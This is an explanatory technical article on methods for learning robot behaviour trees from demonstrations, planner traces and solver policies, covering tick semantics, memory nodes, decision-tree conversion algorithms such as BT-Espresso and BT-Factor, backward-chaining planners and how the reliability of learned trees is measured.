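# Learning behaviour trees from demonstrations and experience: methods and their reliability for robot control

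## What a behaviour tree is and what it means to learn one

A behaviour tree is a program that selects, many times a second, which of a robot's skills should run. A skill is a low-level behaviour, such as driving to a table or picking up a cube, with its own controller for the motors. Computer game programmers developed behaviour trees to control non-player characters, and roboticists later adopted them. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) describes their use in autonomous trucks, industrial assembly and a talking household robot called Jibo.

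Engineers write most of these trees by hand. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) sorted 166 papers by method, and hand-coded trees were the largest group. Learning a tree means using data or trial runs to determine some part of the program that an engineer would otherwise write.

### How a tree runs

The robot's computer sends a signal called a tick to the root of the tree at a fixed rate, and each tick starts one evaluation of the tree. Every node that receives the tick returns a status to its parent: success, failure or running. A condition leaf tests whether something is true and returns success or failure, never running. An action leaf runs a skill and returns running while the skill is under way. The nodes above the leaves control which of their children receive the tick.

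| Node | Where the tick goes | Success | Failure | Running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence | Children in order, up to the first that fails or is running | All children succeed | A child fails | A child is running |
| Selector (or fallback) | Children in order, up to the first that succeeds or is running | A child succeeds | All children fail | A child is running |
| Parallel | Every child | At least M of N children succeed | More than N − M children fail | Otherwise |
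| Inverter | Its only child | The child fails | The child succeeds | The child is running |

The designer of a parallel node chooses its success threshold M. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (2024) gives the two usual choices as "success on all" (M = N) and "success on one" (M = 1). Some libraries do not run a parallel node's children simultaneously, despite the name. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) point out in *BehaVerify* that the Python library PyTrees ticks them one after another.

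The running status lets a robot drop one job for a more urgent one, because control returns to the root while the skill is still working. Some early versions of behaviour trees had only success and failure statuses, so a robot had to finish each action before it considered anything else. Critics at the time called this their main drawback.

Nodes can also share data through a blackboard, a common store of named values. *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) describes a blackboard with five entries for the DelFly, a small flapping-wing drone: four numbers from vision, such as the horizontal position of a window, and the rudder deflection that the tree sets. Two subtrees that use the same entry are no longer independent, so trees with a large blackboard are harder to understand and their parts are harder to reuse. *BehaVerify* (2022), an earlier paper on the same verification tool,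 accepts this drawback for convenience.

### Four ticks and a dropped cube

Take a selector with two children: the condition "cube in hand?" and, after it, the action "pick cube".

| Tick | The world | "Cube in hand?" | "Pick cube" | Selector returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cube on the table | Failure | Running | Running |
| 2 | Cube in the gripper | Success | Not ticked | Success |
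| 3 | Cube has slipped back onto the table | Failure | Running | Running |
| 4 | Cube in the gripper again | Success | Not ticked | Success |

The tree has no rule for dropping the cube. It recovers at tick 3 because it checks the same condition again, and this works only because the condition is about the present. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) argues that a grasping action should return success when the robot is holding an object. A version that returned success because the robot had grasped one in the past would hide the drop.

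A memory node is a sequence or selector that stores the position of the child it had reached and resumes there at the next tick, without rechecking earlier children. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* (Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues, 2024) gives exact code for it, in which the stored position goes back to the first child as soon as the node returns success or failure. Because of this reset, a memory selector on its own still reacts to the dropped cube. With a memory selector in place of the ordinary one, tick 2 skips the condition and goes straight to "pick cube", which returns success because the gripper now holds the cube. That success clears the memory, so at tick 3 the selector starts from the condition again, which fails, and the robot picks the cube up a second time.

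A problem can arise when a memory sequence has the selector as its first child and "carry to delivery table" as its second. At tick 2 the selector succeeds, the carrying skill starts, and the sequence stores that skill's position. If the cube slips before tick 3, the sequence still resumes at the carrying skill without checking the condition again, so the robot drives on with an empty gripper until the skill returns success or failure. An ordinary sequence would tick the selector first, receive running from "pick cube", and halt the carrying skill.

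Engineers still use memory nodes because some actions have no lasting effect that a condition could check. A robot following waypoints satisfies "at waypoint 1" only while it is there. Once it leaves for waypoint 2, the condition becomes false, and an ordinary sequence would send it back to waypoint 1.

*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) defines a tree as a pair (π, r), where π maps the world state x to a command and r maps x to a return status. An ordinary selector combines two trees (π₁, r₁) and (π₂, r₂) by applying π₂ wherever r₁(x) is failure and π₁ everywhere else. An ordinary sequence does the same with success in place of failure. In both cases the combined tree is again a function of x alone, which is what Biggar and colleagues mean by a reactive design. A memory node falls outside this definition because its choice also depends on the stored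 position.

Colledanchise and Ögren's "sequence" is called "ReactiveSequence" in the C++ library BehaviorTree.CPP, where "Sequence" means a sequence with memory. A tree learned under one convention and run under the other looks the same when drawn but responds differently to a dropped cube.

### Why trees and not state machines

The older design is the finite state machine, which has one state per skill and a set of transitions that move the robot between states when events occur. A robot that must respond to any event at any time may need a transition between every pair of states, or n(n − 1) transitions for n skills, and adding a skill then means revisiting them all. In a tree, the inner nodes hold the switching logic, and every subtree has the same interface: it receives a tick and returns a status. In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues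 (2025) built both kinds of controller from identical skills for a robot that fetches cubes. They then added a battery-recharging behaviour and counted the edits, where one edit adds, removes or replaces a node or a link. With one cube to fetch, each design took 8 edits. With five cubes, the tree took 6 and the state machine 26, because every existing state needed its own transition to the new one. The robot behaved the same under either controller, in simulation and on one real machine.

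That equality holds for a state machine built to recover from failures; a plain sequential one needed a reset whenever an action failed. The evidence that behaviour trees are easier to read is weaker. The researchers ran no user study, the five-cube tree had more elements on the page than the state machine (153 against 114), and they concede that state machines are probably easier for a short task in a controlled setting. On this evidence, the tree structure does not explain a learned tree's success rate. Its benefits for learning are that engineers can edit the result and that a learning method can swap any subtree for another and still have a program that runs.

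### What can be learned, and from what

A learning method may fill in any of five parts of a tree, and it usually takes some of them as given.

A tree's structure is its choice of nodes and their order. The wrong order alone can make a tree fail. Iovino, Förster and colleagues give an example of a tree that tests "robot at delivery table?" before "cube in hand?". The robot drives to the delivery table, then leaves to fetch the cube. Leaving makes the first test fail, so the robot turns back, and it repeats this indefinitely. The tree came from backward chaining, a method that starts at the goal and replaces each unmet condition with a skill that achieves it.

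A guard is the combination of conditions under which a skill may run. In the example above, the guard of "pick cube" is "no cube in hand". This guard isn't written in any node, but follows from the action coming after a condition in a selector. A tree's structure and its guards therefore express much of the same logic, and some methods learn the guards first and build the tree from them.

Skills and predicates connect that logic to the physical robot. A predicate is a true-or-false statement about the world computed from sensor data, and conditions test predicates. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) uses trained networks for both. Each action that moves the robot has its own model trained to imitate human demonstrations. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, evaluates the conditions from camera images. If the check after an action fails, the tree retries the action,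 making at most three attempts before it alerts staff. This recovery depends on the vision-language model's accuracy, because a wrong "yes" ends the retries before the action has succeeded.

Predicates can also be obtained from the demonstrations. *Learning Compositional Behaviors from Demonstration and Language* (2025) starts with a description of what must be true before each behaviour and what the behaviour makes true. In a recording already divided into behaviours, the method labels a behaviour's preconditions true and its effects false just before it begins, labels the effects true when it ends, and keeps each label until another behaviour changes it. Nobody has to label the frames by hand, but an error in a description carries over to every label derived from it.

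The last part of a behaviour tree to learn is its numerical parameters. Each condition on the DelFly had two settings, the quantity to read and the threshold to compare it with. *Learning of Parameters in Behavior Trees for Movement Skills* (2021) covers the same kind of learning for the settings of a robot's movements.

The material to learn from also differs, and it limits what a method can find out:

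- Demonstrations record what a person did in each state that came up. They contain nothing about states the person never entered.
- Planner traces are recordings of a planning program at work. Researchers can produce as many as they like, and the traces are as good as the planner's model of the task. *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (2024) cites a method that turns such expert plans into trees.
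- Rewards are numbers that the robot receives as it acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its choices to collect more of them.
- A fitness score is one number for a whole run. It suits genetic programming, a search that keeps a population of trees, recombines and mutates them, and retains the best scorers.
- Trained language models have absorbed text and code, some of it about robots. Early work had them fill in templates; according to *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026), more recent systems write complete executable trees.

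A system can combine several of these, for instance by generating a first tree from a demonstration and then improving it through trial and error.

### Three kinds of reliability

The weakest claim about a learned tree is that it selects the same skill as its teacher in the recorded situations. This is easy to measure, but even a perfect match doesn't determine what the tree does in other situations. Suppose that in every demonstration the robot picks up the cube and carries it across without dropping it. The ordinary sequence and the memory sequence described above both fit those recordings exactly, but only the ordinary sequence goes back for a fallen cube.

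A stronger claim is that the tree works in situations nobody demonstrated. The evidence is a success rate over trials, which depends on how the experimenters chose the new situations. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of how trees cope when the designer's assumptions fail, for example because sensors conflict, actuators misbehave or the mission changes. It found that in many cases the adaptation has to be in the tree already, as a condition or a fallback branch. A learned tree then has to get that condition or branch from the training data or from whatever the method adds to them.

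The third claim is that the tree satisfies a stated property in every modelled situation. Proving it requires an environment model, which describes how the world may respond to the robot. Model checking, an exhaustive automatic search of a system's states, then either proves the property or returns a counterexample. Serbinowska and colleagues illustrate this with a drone on a 20 by 20 grid that receives a new goal whenever it reaches the old one. The checker covers every possible goal instead of sampling a few. The proof holds only under the model's assumptions, which here include that the environment does not change during a tick. It therefore does not cover a cube that slips after the condition has returned success but before the tick ends.

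A safety property, one of two kinds of property, states that something bad never happens. A forklift, for instance, might be required never to drive while the condition "safe" is false. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* gives an example in which this condition comes first in the tree, so its failure makes the whole tree fail and triggers an emergency stop. This protection depends on ordinary nodes, because a memory sequence would check "safe" once and not again while the truck drove.

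A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as that the cube eventually lies on the delivery table. The robot that shuttles between the cube and the table violates this property without doing anything dangerous, while a robot that never moves would satisfy most safety properties but deliver nothing. One recording of the forklift moving when it should not is enough to refute the safety property, but no finite recording can refute the liveness property, since the cube might have arrived later. Refuting it requires reasoning about endless runs, for instance by finding a loop that the robot can never leave. Proving a liveness property also requires stronger assumptions about the environment. If the model allows the cube to slip after every grasp, no tree can guarantee delivery, so a proof has to assume that the slipping eventually stops.

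## Converting recorded choices into a tree by way of a decision tree

Most methods that learn a behaviour tree from demonstrations start from pairs of a state and the action the demonstrator chose in it. A standard algorithm fits these pairs with a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests with an action at the end of every path. A conversion program then rewrites the decision tree as a behaviour tree. *RE:BT-Espresso* (Wathieu, Groechel and colleagues, 2022) calls this the primary way to learn a behaviour tree from demonstration. The goal is to match the demonstrator's choices in the recorded situations, which is the weakest of the three reliability claims.

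The approach began in computer games, where Sagredo-Olivenza and colleagues (2017) trained decision trees to help game designers write non-player characters. Gustavsson, Iovino and colleagues (2021) note in *Combining Context Awareness and Planning to Learn Behavior Trees from Demonstration* that a designer still had to tune the parameters of the result before using it. In *Learning Behavior Trees from Demonstration*, French, Wu and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a house-cleaning task performed by a mobile manipulator, a robot arm on a moving base. Their conversion algorithm, BT-Espresso, uses Espresso, a program that chip designers developed to shorten logical expressions.

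An earlier attempt did not use a decision tree. In *Building Behavior Trees from Observations in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Robertson and Watson recorded expert StarCraft players, turned each recording into one long sequence, and put all the sequences under a selector. They then merged recurring stretches with software that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. The trees were more compact than the recordings, but according to Gustavsson and colleagues they could still exceed 50,000 nodes. Robertson and Watson had also not yet found a way to extract the players' reactions to events. A recording contains the order of events but not the reasons for them, and fitting a decision tree is a way to guess those reasons.

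### Fitting the decision tree

For example, a robot might have two skills, "stop" and "drive", and three conditions: whether it is holding something, whether an obstacle is near, and whether the battery is low. Its demonstrator stops it when it is holding something and either an obstacle is near or the battery is low. Otherwise the robot drives.

The fitting algorithm looks for the single test that best separates the "stop" records from the "drive" records. A common measure is Gini impurity, 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each action, which is zero when a group contains only one action. Suppose there are 100 records, 70 of "drive" and 30 of "stop". Their impurity is 1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42. Testing "holding?" splits them into 50 records without a load, all "drive" (impurity 0), and 50 with a load, 20 "drive" and 30 "stop" (impurity 0.48). The weighted average falls to 0.24. The algorithm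 keeps the test that lowers this average most, then repeats the search inside each group. Here it could end with this flowchart:

- Not holding: drive.
- Holding, obstacle near: stop.
- Holding, no obstacle, battery low: stop.
- Holding, no obstacle, battery not low: drive.

In real recordings, a group at the end of a path often contains several actions, and the algorithm picks the most frequent one. To keep the flowchart from fitting chance patterns in the data, engineers limit its depth or prune it, which means cutting off branches that improve the fit only slightly.

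The flowchart covers every combination of conditions, including those that nobody recorded. Combinations missing from the training data are called don't-care states, because the method can assign any skill to them. If no recording shows the robot holding something while its battery is low, nothing in the data leads the algorithm to test the battery. The robot will keep driving in that situation, and an engineer reading the finished tree will see no sign that a battery condition is missing.

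### From paths to nodes

Colledanchise and Ögren prove that every decision tree has an equivalent behaviour tree. A decision "if P then X, otherwise Y" becomes a selector whose first child is a sequence of the condition P and the subtree X, and whose second child is Y. The same condition values then always lead to the same action in both trees. This requires the actions to return running. If X could return failure, the selector would go on to Y while P was still true, whereas the decision tree runs Y only when P is false.

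BT-Espresso simplifies the flowchart's rules before it builds any nodes. It treats each route through the flowchart as a rule and joins the rules that end in the same action with "or". In the example, the rule for stopping starts as "(holding and obstacle) or (holding and no obstacle and battery low)". "No obstacle" is unnecessary here because the robot stops anyway when it is holding something near an obstacle. A logic minimiser finds and deletes such terms. "And" then becomes a sequence, and "or" becomes a selector.

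| Guard of "stop" | Selectors | Sequences | Conditions | Total nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (holding and obstacle) or (holding and no obstacle and battery low) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| (holding and obstacle) or (holding and battery low) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| holding and (obstacle or battery low) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

All three guards are true in the same three of the eight possible combinations. The minimiser can turn the first row into the second but not the third, because its output is always a list of "and" terms joined by "or". Reaching the third row requires factoring, which BT-Espresso lacks. French and colleagues included both Espresso, which searches heuristically, and a tabular minimiser. A co-author's summary describes the pruning as free of performance loss, as expected, since minimisation does not change the logic.

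BT-Espresso completes the behaviour tree by placing each guard before its action in a sequence and putting all the sequences under one parallel node. This is safe as long as the rules exclude one another. Rules read directly from a decision tree do so because every state follows exactly one path. Anyone who later adds a rule by hand has to preserve this property, or the robot may receive two commands at once.

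A selector at the root would make the tree shorter, because "drive" would need no guard if it followed "stop" and its guard as the first child. But if "stop" failed, the selector would tick "drive". The parallel version avoids this because "drive" keeps its own guard.

Gustavsson and colleagues, who developed a competing method, criticise BT-Espresso on other grounds. In their reading the learned tree encodes the whole state and action space, including parts the robot never uses. It also fixes the frame of reference inside each action, so a skill that places an object in one spot cannot place it in another. And it makes no use of what engineers already know about an action's effects, which leaves the robot unable to do anything that nobody demonstrated, even when the situation requires it. The last point seems the most serious to me-

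 the rules record when the demonstrator acted, and nothing about what the action was supposed to achieve.

### What RE:BT-Espresso added

RE:BT-Espresso is the successor that Wathieu and colleagues built on BT-Espresso. Two of its changes shorten the tree without altering its logic.

Espresso treats every condition as an unrelated true-or-false variable, so it keeps both "distance below 0.5" and "distance below 0.3" in one rule, although the second makes the first redundant. RE:BT-Espresso compares the numbers and deletes the looser condition. It also does the factoring from the last row of the table: if every term of a rule shares a condition, it moves that condition to the front.

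The remaining changes add node types that BT-Espresso never produces. When a rule set contains both "distance below 0.5" and "distance at least 0.5", the program writes the second as an inverter over the first, so a reader can see that they are opposites.

RE:BT-Espresso also treats ambiguous leaves differently. These are leaves where the demonstrator did different things in what looks like the same state. BT-Espresso keeps only the most frequent action, while RE:BT-Espresso keeps every action whose count is at least (1 − δ) times the highest count, with δ set by the user. If δ = 0.3 and a leaf holds 50 records of "stop", 40 of "slow down" and 10 of "drive", the cut-off is 35, so "stop" and "slow down" are both kept. The program puts them under one node, and the user decides whether it should be a parallel node or a selector.

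The most ambitious addition recovers sequences. If a robot turns, goes forward and turns again while its sensors give the same readings, no test on the current state can separate "turn" from "go". Wathieu and colleagues therefore add a column to the data for the last action, meaning the most recent action that differs from the present one, and let the decision tree test it. The program then draws a graph with an arrow from each last action to the action that followed. A chain of arrows becomes a sequence node, and a loop becomes a repeater, which runs its children repeatedly until one fails. Each later action in the chain keeps its other conditions, since these may have changed while the previous action ran. As with any sequence, the response to a disturbance depends on whether the node has memory.

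These extra sequences and ambiguous-action nodes are suggestions. Attaching them all to the main tree would make actions conflict, so a person has to choose among them and edit the tree by hand.

### How close the learned trees came

Before 2022, researchers usually tested this route by learning a tree for one task and checking that the robot completed it. Wathieu and colleagues wanted a score they could compare across many trees, so they replaced the human demonstrator with randomly generated behaviour trees. The learner saw only a log of what each tree did, and the researchers measured how closely the learned tree resembled the original.

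They set up 100 configurations, each with two or three random subtrees under a common root, and ran each for 20,000 time steps. At every step the simulator gave each environment variable a new random value between 0 and 1, ticked the tree once, and logged the variables and the resulting actions. Both algorithms then learned from the log. The decision trees were at most five levels deep, and each degree of pruning produced one behaviour tree.

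The score was graph edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of nodes and links that turns one graph into another. Computing it exactly is impractical for large graphs, so the researchers used an approximation. The computation for two configurations still had not finished after two weeks, which left 98 configurations with 234 subtrees.

| Score for each source subtree | RE:BT-Espresso closer | Tied | BT-Espresso closer |
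| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best match over all pruning levels | 54 | 178 | 2 |
| Median over all pruning levels | 52 | 179 | 3 |

RE:BT-Espresso almost never did worse than BT-Espresso, but it did no better on about three quarters of the subtrees. The test also favoured it, because the source trees contained repeaters and other nodes that BT-Espresso cannot generate. RE:BT-Espresso produced a repeater for 106 of the 125 source subtrees that had one, and it got the number of ambiguous-action nodes exactly right in 65 of 95 subtrees.

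In a separate run that isolated the two shortening steps, they made 1,649 of 2,250 trees smaller, with a median reduction of 7.82% and a maximum of 31.25%. For a tree of 50 nodes, the median reduction is about four nodes, which is unlikely to change how easy the tree is to read. Wathieu and colleagues assume that removing redundancy helps readers, but they ran no user study to test this.

Edit distance has a more basic weakness: it compares shapes, not behaviour. The seven-node and five-node guards in the table above behave identically, yet turning one into the other takes at least four edits because the shorter one has two fewer nodes and two fewer links. A plain graph also does not record the order of a node's children, so swapping two children of a selector can leave the edit distance at zero and still change what the robot does.

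The random variables further limit what the result shows. In a real demonstration, the robot's last action largely determines its next state; after a successful grasp, for example, it is holding the cube. In this simulator, actions had no effect on the variables. The learner therefore received 20,000 examples without human mistakes, spread over the whole range of combinations, including many that a human demonstrator would never produce. A person's recordings are sparser and cluster around the states of a task that is going well. The experiment did not test how well the algorithm recovers a policy from such data.

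### Learning from expert plans

Gugliermo, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Planning Domains from Execution Traces*, did test behaviour. Their data were execution traces, which are snapshots of the state and action recorded while running plans that human experts had written. The setting was industrial logistics, and two of the researchers work at the truck maker Scania. Their algorithm, BT-Factor, published separately that year in *Learning Behavior Trees From Planning Experts Using Decision Tree and Logic Factorization*, fits the decision tree with the program C5.0 and then factors the rules with a procedure from circuit design.

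BT-Factor takes the condition that occurs in the most terms and rewrites the rule as p·q + r, where multiplication stands for "and" and addition for "or". For the stopping rule, p is "holding", q is "obstacle or battery low", and r is empty. If the rule gains a third reason to stop, such as a pressed emergency button, no condition is common to every term, so RE:BT-Espresso has nothing to move to the front. BT-Factor still extracts "holding" from the two terms that contain it and leaves the button in r.

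The researchers compared the two algorithms in 200 simulations of a vehicle with a battery, two loading areas, a depot and a charging station. A run counted as correct if the vehicle could carry out its policy for the whole simulation.

| Algorithm | Correct runs | Mean material delivered | Mean where RE:BT-Espresso was correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BT-Factor | 100% | 38.5 | 37.9 |
| RE:BT-Espresso, tree chosen by material delivered | 62.5% | 32.4 | 36.7 |
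| RE:BT-Espresso, unpruned tree | 72% | not given | not given |

RE:BT-Espresso produces a tree for each pruning level and leaves the choice to the user, so the researchers had to supply a rule for choosing. Their rule did worse on correctness than no pruning. This may be because pruning removes rarely used branches, and a vehicle rarely needs its charging branch but cannot operate without it. In the runs where RE:BT-Espresso worked, it and BT-Factor delivered nearly the same amount, so most of BT-Factor's advantage comes from avoiding failures. These results come from one simulated site.

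Gugliermo and colleagues then added noise to the traces, and BT-Factor still discarded the outliers as long as the signal-to-noise ratio was above 5. This result is relevant to demonstrators who make occasional mistakes, though artificial noise is easier to filter out than mistakes a demonstrator makes consistently.

The researchers wanted the tree mainly so that a planning expert could inspect and correct it, as a step towards a model that an automatic planner could use. Such a model needs each action's preconditions and effects. The decision tree provides the preconditions, since it contains the tests that led to each action. The effects are harder to obtain because some variables change by themselves, such as the battery level, which drops even when the vehicle does nothing. The researchers were exploring a comparison of how the state changes with and without an action. Gustavsson and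 colleagues complained that similar knowledge was missing.

### Measuring a tree

The same progress report complains that experts have no agreed, quantifiable way to evaluate a behaviour tree. Gugliermo returned to the subject with other co-authors in a journal article, *Evaluating behavior trees* (2024). The studies so far have each used something different:

| Measure | Used by | What it misses |
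| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of nodes | Wathieu, Gugliermo | Whether the tree does the task |
| Graph edit distance to a source tree | Wathieu | Behaviour; it also requires a source tree, which a human demonstrator cannot supply |
| Edits needed to add a behaviour | Iovino | Whether the original behaviour was right |
| Share of correct runs | Gugliermo | Situations outside the simulated ones |
| Material delivered | Gugliermo | Any task other than delivery |

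For trees with only yes-or-no conditions and no memory nodes, a program can compare the behaviour of two trees with little computation by checking whether they select the same action under every combination of conditions. Ten conditions give only 1,024 combinations. This check would have revealed both errors of edit distance described above. It would still give a combination that never occurs as much weight as a common one, unless someone also estimated how often each occurs.

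### Policies from a solver instead of a person

In recent work, the input to the conversion has often been a policy calculated by a computer rather than recorded from a human. In *Communicating Intent as Behaviour Trees for Decentralised Multi Robot Coordination*, each robot in a team computes a plan that depends on what the others do, shortens it by algebraic simplification, and sends it to its teammates as a behaviour tree. In simulated planning problems, teams using this method coordinated better than teams using the standard version of the same planner.

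*Planning under Uncertainty from Behaviour Trees* (2025) improves a tree that an engineer wrote. The software, REFINE-PLAN, takes the state variables from the tree's conditions and blackboard. It then has the robot perform random actions in a simulator and uses the results to estimate the probability of each outcome of an action and its cost. From these estimates it builds a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with uncertain outcomes, and solves it for a policy. Finally, it converts the policy into a behaviour tree with a version of BT-Factor.

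CONVINCE's *REFINE-PLAN Tutorial* shows a robot looking for a loaf of bread, which is on the dining table with probability 0.5, the side table with 0.3, and the fridge or the kitchen table with 0.1 each. The engineer's tree sends the robot clockwise, so it reaches the likely places last. If it visits the fridge, kitchen table, side table and dining table in that order, it checks 3.2 places on average. The refined tree sends it counterclockwise, and in the reverse order it checks 1.8 on average. In the paper's experiments, refinement shortened completion times for navigation and search tasks.

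A solver's policy avoids much of the problem with human recordings because it assigns an action to every state in the model. The decision tree then only has to compress a complete table, with no need to infer what the demonstrator would have done in unrecorded states. The model, and in this case the simulator behind it, remains uncertain.

The software is another source of error. Street, in *refine_plan.algorithms.gfactor*, rewrote the factoring code for REFINE-PLAN and fixed bugs in the published implementation. He was also unsure whether the procedure in Gugliermo's paper matches the thesis it came from. The documentation doesn't indicate whether the bugs affected any reported result. Street's converter accepts only deterministic policies without memory, so it could not represent the last-action sequences of RE:BT-Espresso. It also inserts a default action wherever the policy has none,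 such as at the goal.

The decision-tree step has improved separately. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) search for the smallest tree that performs almost as well as the best policy, instead of copying a given policy exactly. On a problem with 1.5 million states, they made an existing decision tree 90% smaller and lost 1% of the optimal performance. Tidying the logic saved only 7.82%, although the two figures come from different problems. The tree can shrink this much because it may depart from the original policy where doing so barely reduces performance. However, a small average loss does not guarantee that a safety property still holds, because a rare dangerous state may contribute almost nothing to the average.

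*ConceptTree* (2026) learns a set of meaningful concepts for a robot manipulation task, then trains a decision tree in which each test concerns one concept. An engineer can change a concept's value by hand and see whether the decision changes. *ConceptTree* stops at the decision tree, but Colledanchise and Ögren's construction would convert it directly into a behaviour tree. The conditions in that behaviour tree would be only as reliable as the network that computes the concepts.

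## Building a tree from one demonstration with a planner

Unlike BT-Espresso, a planner works from a goal and a description of what each skill achieves, so it can build a tree for a task that nobody has carried out from start to finish. The demonstration only has to supply the goal and the context, such as which object a cube's final position depends on.

Most of this work uses the backward-chaining planner from *Towards Blended Reactive Planning and Acting using Behavior Trees* (Colledanchise, Almeida and Ögren, 2016). The planner takes as input a table of each skill's preconditions and effects.

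### Chaining backwards from the goal

Iovino and colleagues use the goal "cube 2 in delivery" as their example. It needs three kinds of skill:

| Skill | Preconditions | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place cube 2 | Cube 2 in hand, robot at delivery | Cube 2 in delivery |
| Pick cube 2 | Robot at cube 2 | Cube 2 in hand |
| Move to a place | None | Robot at that place |

The planner starts with a tree of one node, the condition "cube 2 in delivery?", and ticks it. When the tick returns failure, the planner looks for a skill whose effects include that condition. It then replaces the condition with a selector whose first child is the condition and whose second child is a sequence of the skill's preconditions followed by the skill. It repeats this for each precondition that fails.

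1. "Cube 2 in delivery?" fails, and "place cube 2" achieves it. The new subtree brings in two preconditions, "cube 2 in hand?" and "robot at delivery?". The tree has 6 nodes.
2. "Cube 2 in hand?" fails, and "pick cube 2" achieves it. This adds the precondition "robot at cube 2?". The tree has 10 nodes.
3. "Robot at cube 2?" fails, and "move to cube 2" achieves it. This skill has no preconditions, so it needs no sequence around it. The tree has 12 nodes.
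4. "Robot at delivery?" fails, and "move to delivery" achieves it. The tree has 14 nodes and no unexpanded conditions.

The finished tree looks like this:

- Selector
  - Cube 2 in delivery?
  - Sequence
    - Selector
      - Cube 2 in hand?
      - Sequence
        - Selector
          - Robot at cube 2?
          - Move to cube 2
        - Pick cube 2
    - Selector
      - Robot at delivery?
      - Move to delivery
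    - Place cube 2

If several skills achieve the same condition, the original algorithm puts all of them under the selector as alternatives. In Colledanchise and Ögren's example, a robot that fails to open a door then checks whether the door is weak and whether the robot has a crowbar.

The order of the preconditions matters. Swapping the two preconditions of "place cube 2" in this tree makes the robot shuttle forever between the cube and the delivery table. Iovino and colleagues avoid this by comparing the order of the preconditions with the order of the actions in the plan.

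Colledanchise and colleagues address a harder case, where a new subtree undoes the work of an old one. Their robot is carrying a cube when a sphere blocks its path. Moving the sphere requires an empty hand, but the tree reaches the new subtree only while the robot is holding the cube. The planner detects the conflict and moves the new subtree to the left, so that it runs earlier, until the conflict disappears. The robot then puts the cube down, clears the sphere and goes back for the cube. The researchers assume a conflict-free order always exists. They showed the method in simulation on a mobile arm with people moving objects in its way and on a two-armed robot assembling a phone, but gave no success rates.

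### A dropped cube in the finished tree

The tree has no memory nodes. Suppose cube 2 slips from the gripper while the robot is driving to the delivery area, and the robot travels another metre before its sensors detect the loss.

| Situation | Cube 2 in delivery? | Cube 2 in hand? | Robot at cube 2? | Robot at delivery? | Skill that runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying the cube | Failure | Success | Not ticked | Failure | Move to delivery |
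| Cube on the floor, a metre behind | Failure | Failure | Failure | Not ticked | Move to cube 2 |
| Robot back at the cube | Failure | Failure | Success | Not ticked | Pick cube 2 |
| Cube in hand again | Failure | Success | Not ticked | Failure | Move to delivery |
| Robot at the delivery area | Failure | Success | Not ticked | Success | Place cube 2 |
| Cube delivered | Success | Not ticked | Not ticked | Not ticked | None |

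The robot can handle a dropped cube without a demonstration of that case and without planning again. It handles help the same way as interference. If a colleague picks up the fallen cube and puts it in the delivery area, the tree's first condition succeeds and the robot stops.

This recovery works only if the disturbance changes a condition that the tree checks and the skill attached to that condition can restore it. The 14-node tree never checks whether the gripper is empty, for example. If someone puts cube 3 in the gripper, the robot will drive to cube 2 and try to pick it up with the gripper full, unless the skill has its own check. Colledanchise and colleagues list an empty hand among the preconditions of picking, so their planner would add the missing step. Proofs that backward-chained trees reach their goal, such as the one that *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers*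 (2023) generalises, also assume that the table of preconditions and effects is correct.

### Inferring the goal and the context

Gustavsson and colleagues, at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm and the robot maker ABB, connected this planner to human demonstrations. A person guides the arm of an ABB YuMi robot by hand and chooses "pick", "place" or "drop" on a screen at each important pose. Engineers write the preconditions and effects of these skills beforehand. "Place" and "drop" both open the gripper but have different success tests. "Place" succeeds if the object lies within 5 cm of the target. "Drop", which suits a waste bin where things may bounce, succeeds if the object ends up inside a cylinder with a radius of 10 cm.

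The software first works out each action's reference frame, meaning the object relative to which the action's position stays constant. It records every pose relative to each object that the user has listed as relevant, then looks for clusters. Suppose a person drops a cube into a box in three demonstrations, with the box 10, 40 and 70 cm along the table, and lets go of the cube at 12, 41 and 72 cm. The three release positions are about 30 cm apart along the table, but they form a tight cluster relative to the box, at 2, 1 and 2 cm from it. A cluster's score is the number of points divided by the largest distance from their mean, here 3 / 0.67, or about 4.5. The software keeps the frame with the best score, so the learned tree drops the cube in the box wherever the box is.

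The clustering needs at least three points. A single demonstration is enough to produce a tree, but with only one, the robot repeats the recorded positions and succeeds only if everything starts where it did in the demonstration.

The software assumes that each demonstration ended with the task complete, so it finds the goal by going through the actions from last to first and collecting their effects. It discards effects that later steps cancel, using a list of incompatible conditions, such as an open gripper and a cube in the gripper. If demonstrations end in different goals, it builds a separate tree for each goal and puts the trees under a selector. To order the steps, it finds each pair of actions that always occurred in the same order and makes the effect of the earlier one a precondition of the later one. If two actions occurred in both orders, it treats their order as irrelevant and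 leaves it to the planner.

That last rule fails when the same action occurs twice in one task. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which the researchers reproduced with three cubes, the smallest piece goes on top of the middle one at two different stages. Everything between those stages happens both after one occurrence and before the other, so the software would find contradictory orderings and discard them all. The planner then gets stuck halfway. The researchers solved this by clustering the positions relative to several objects. The two occurrences have the same position relative to the middle piece but different positions relative to the largest one, so the software treats them as different actions.

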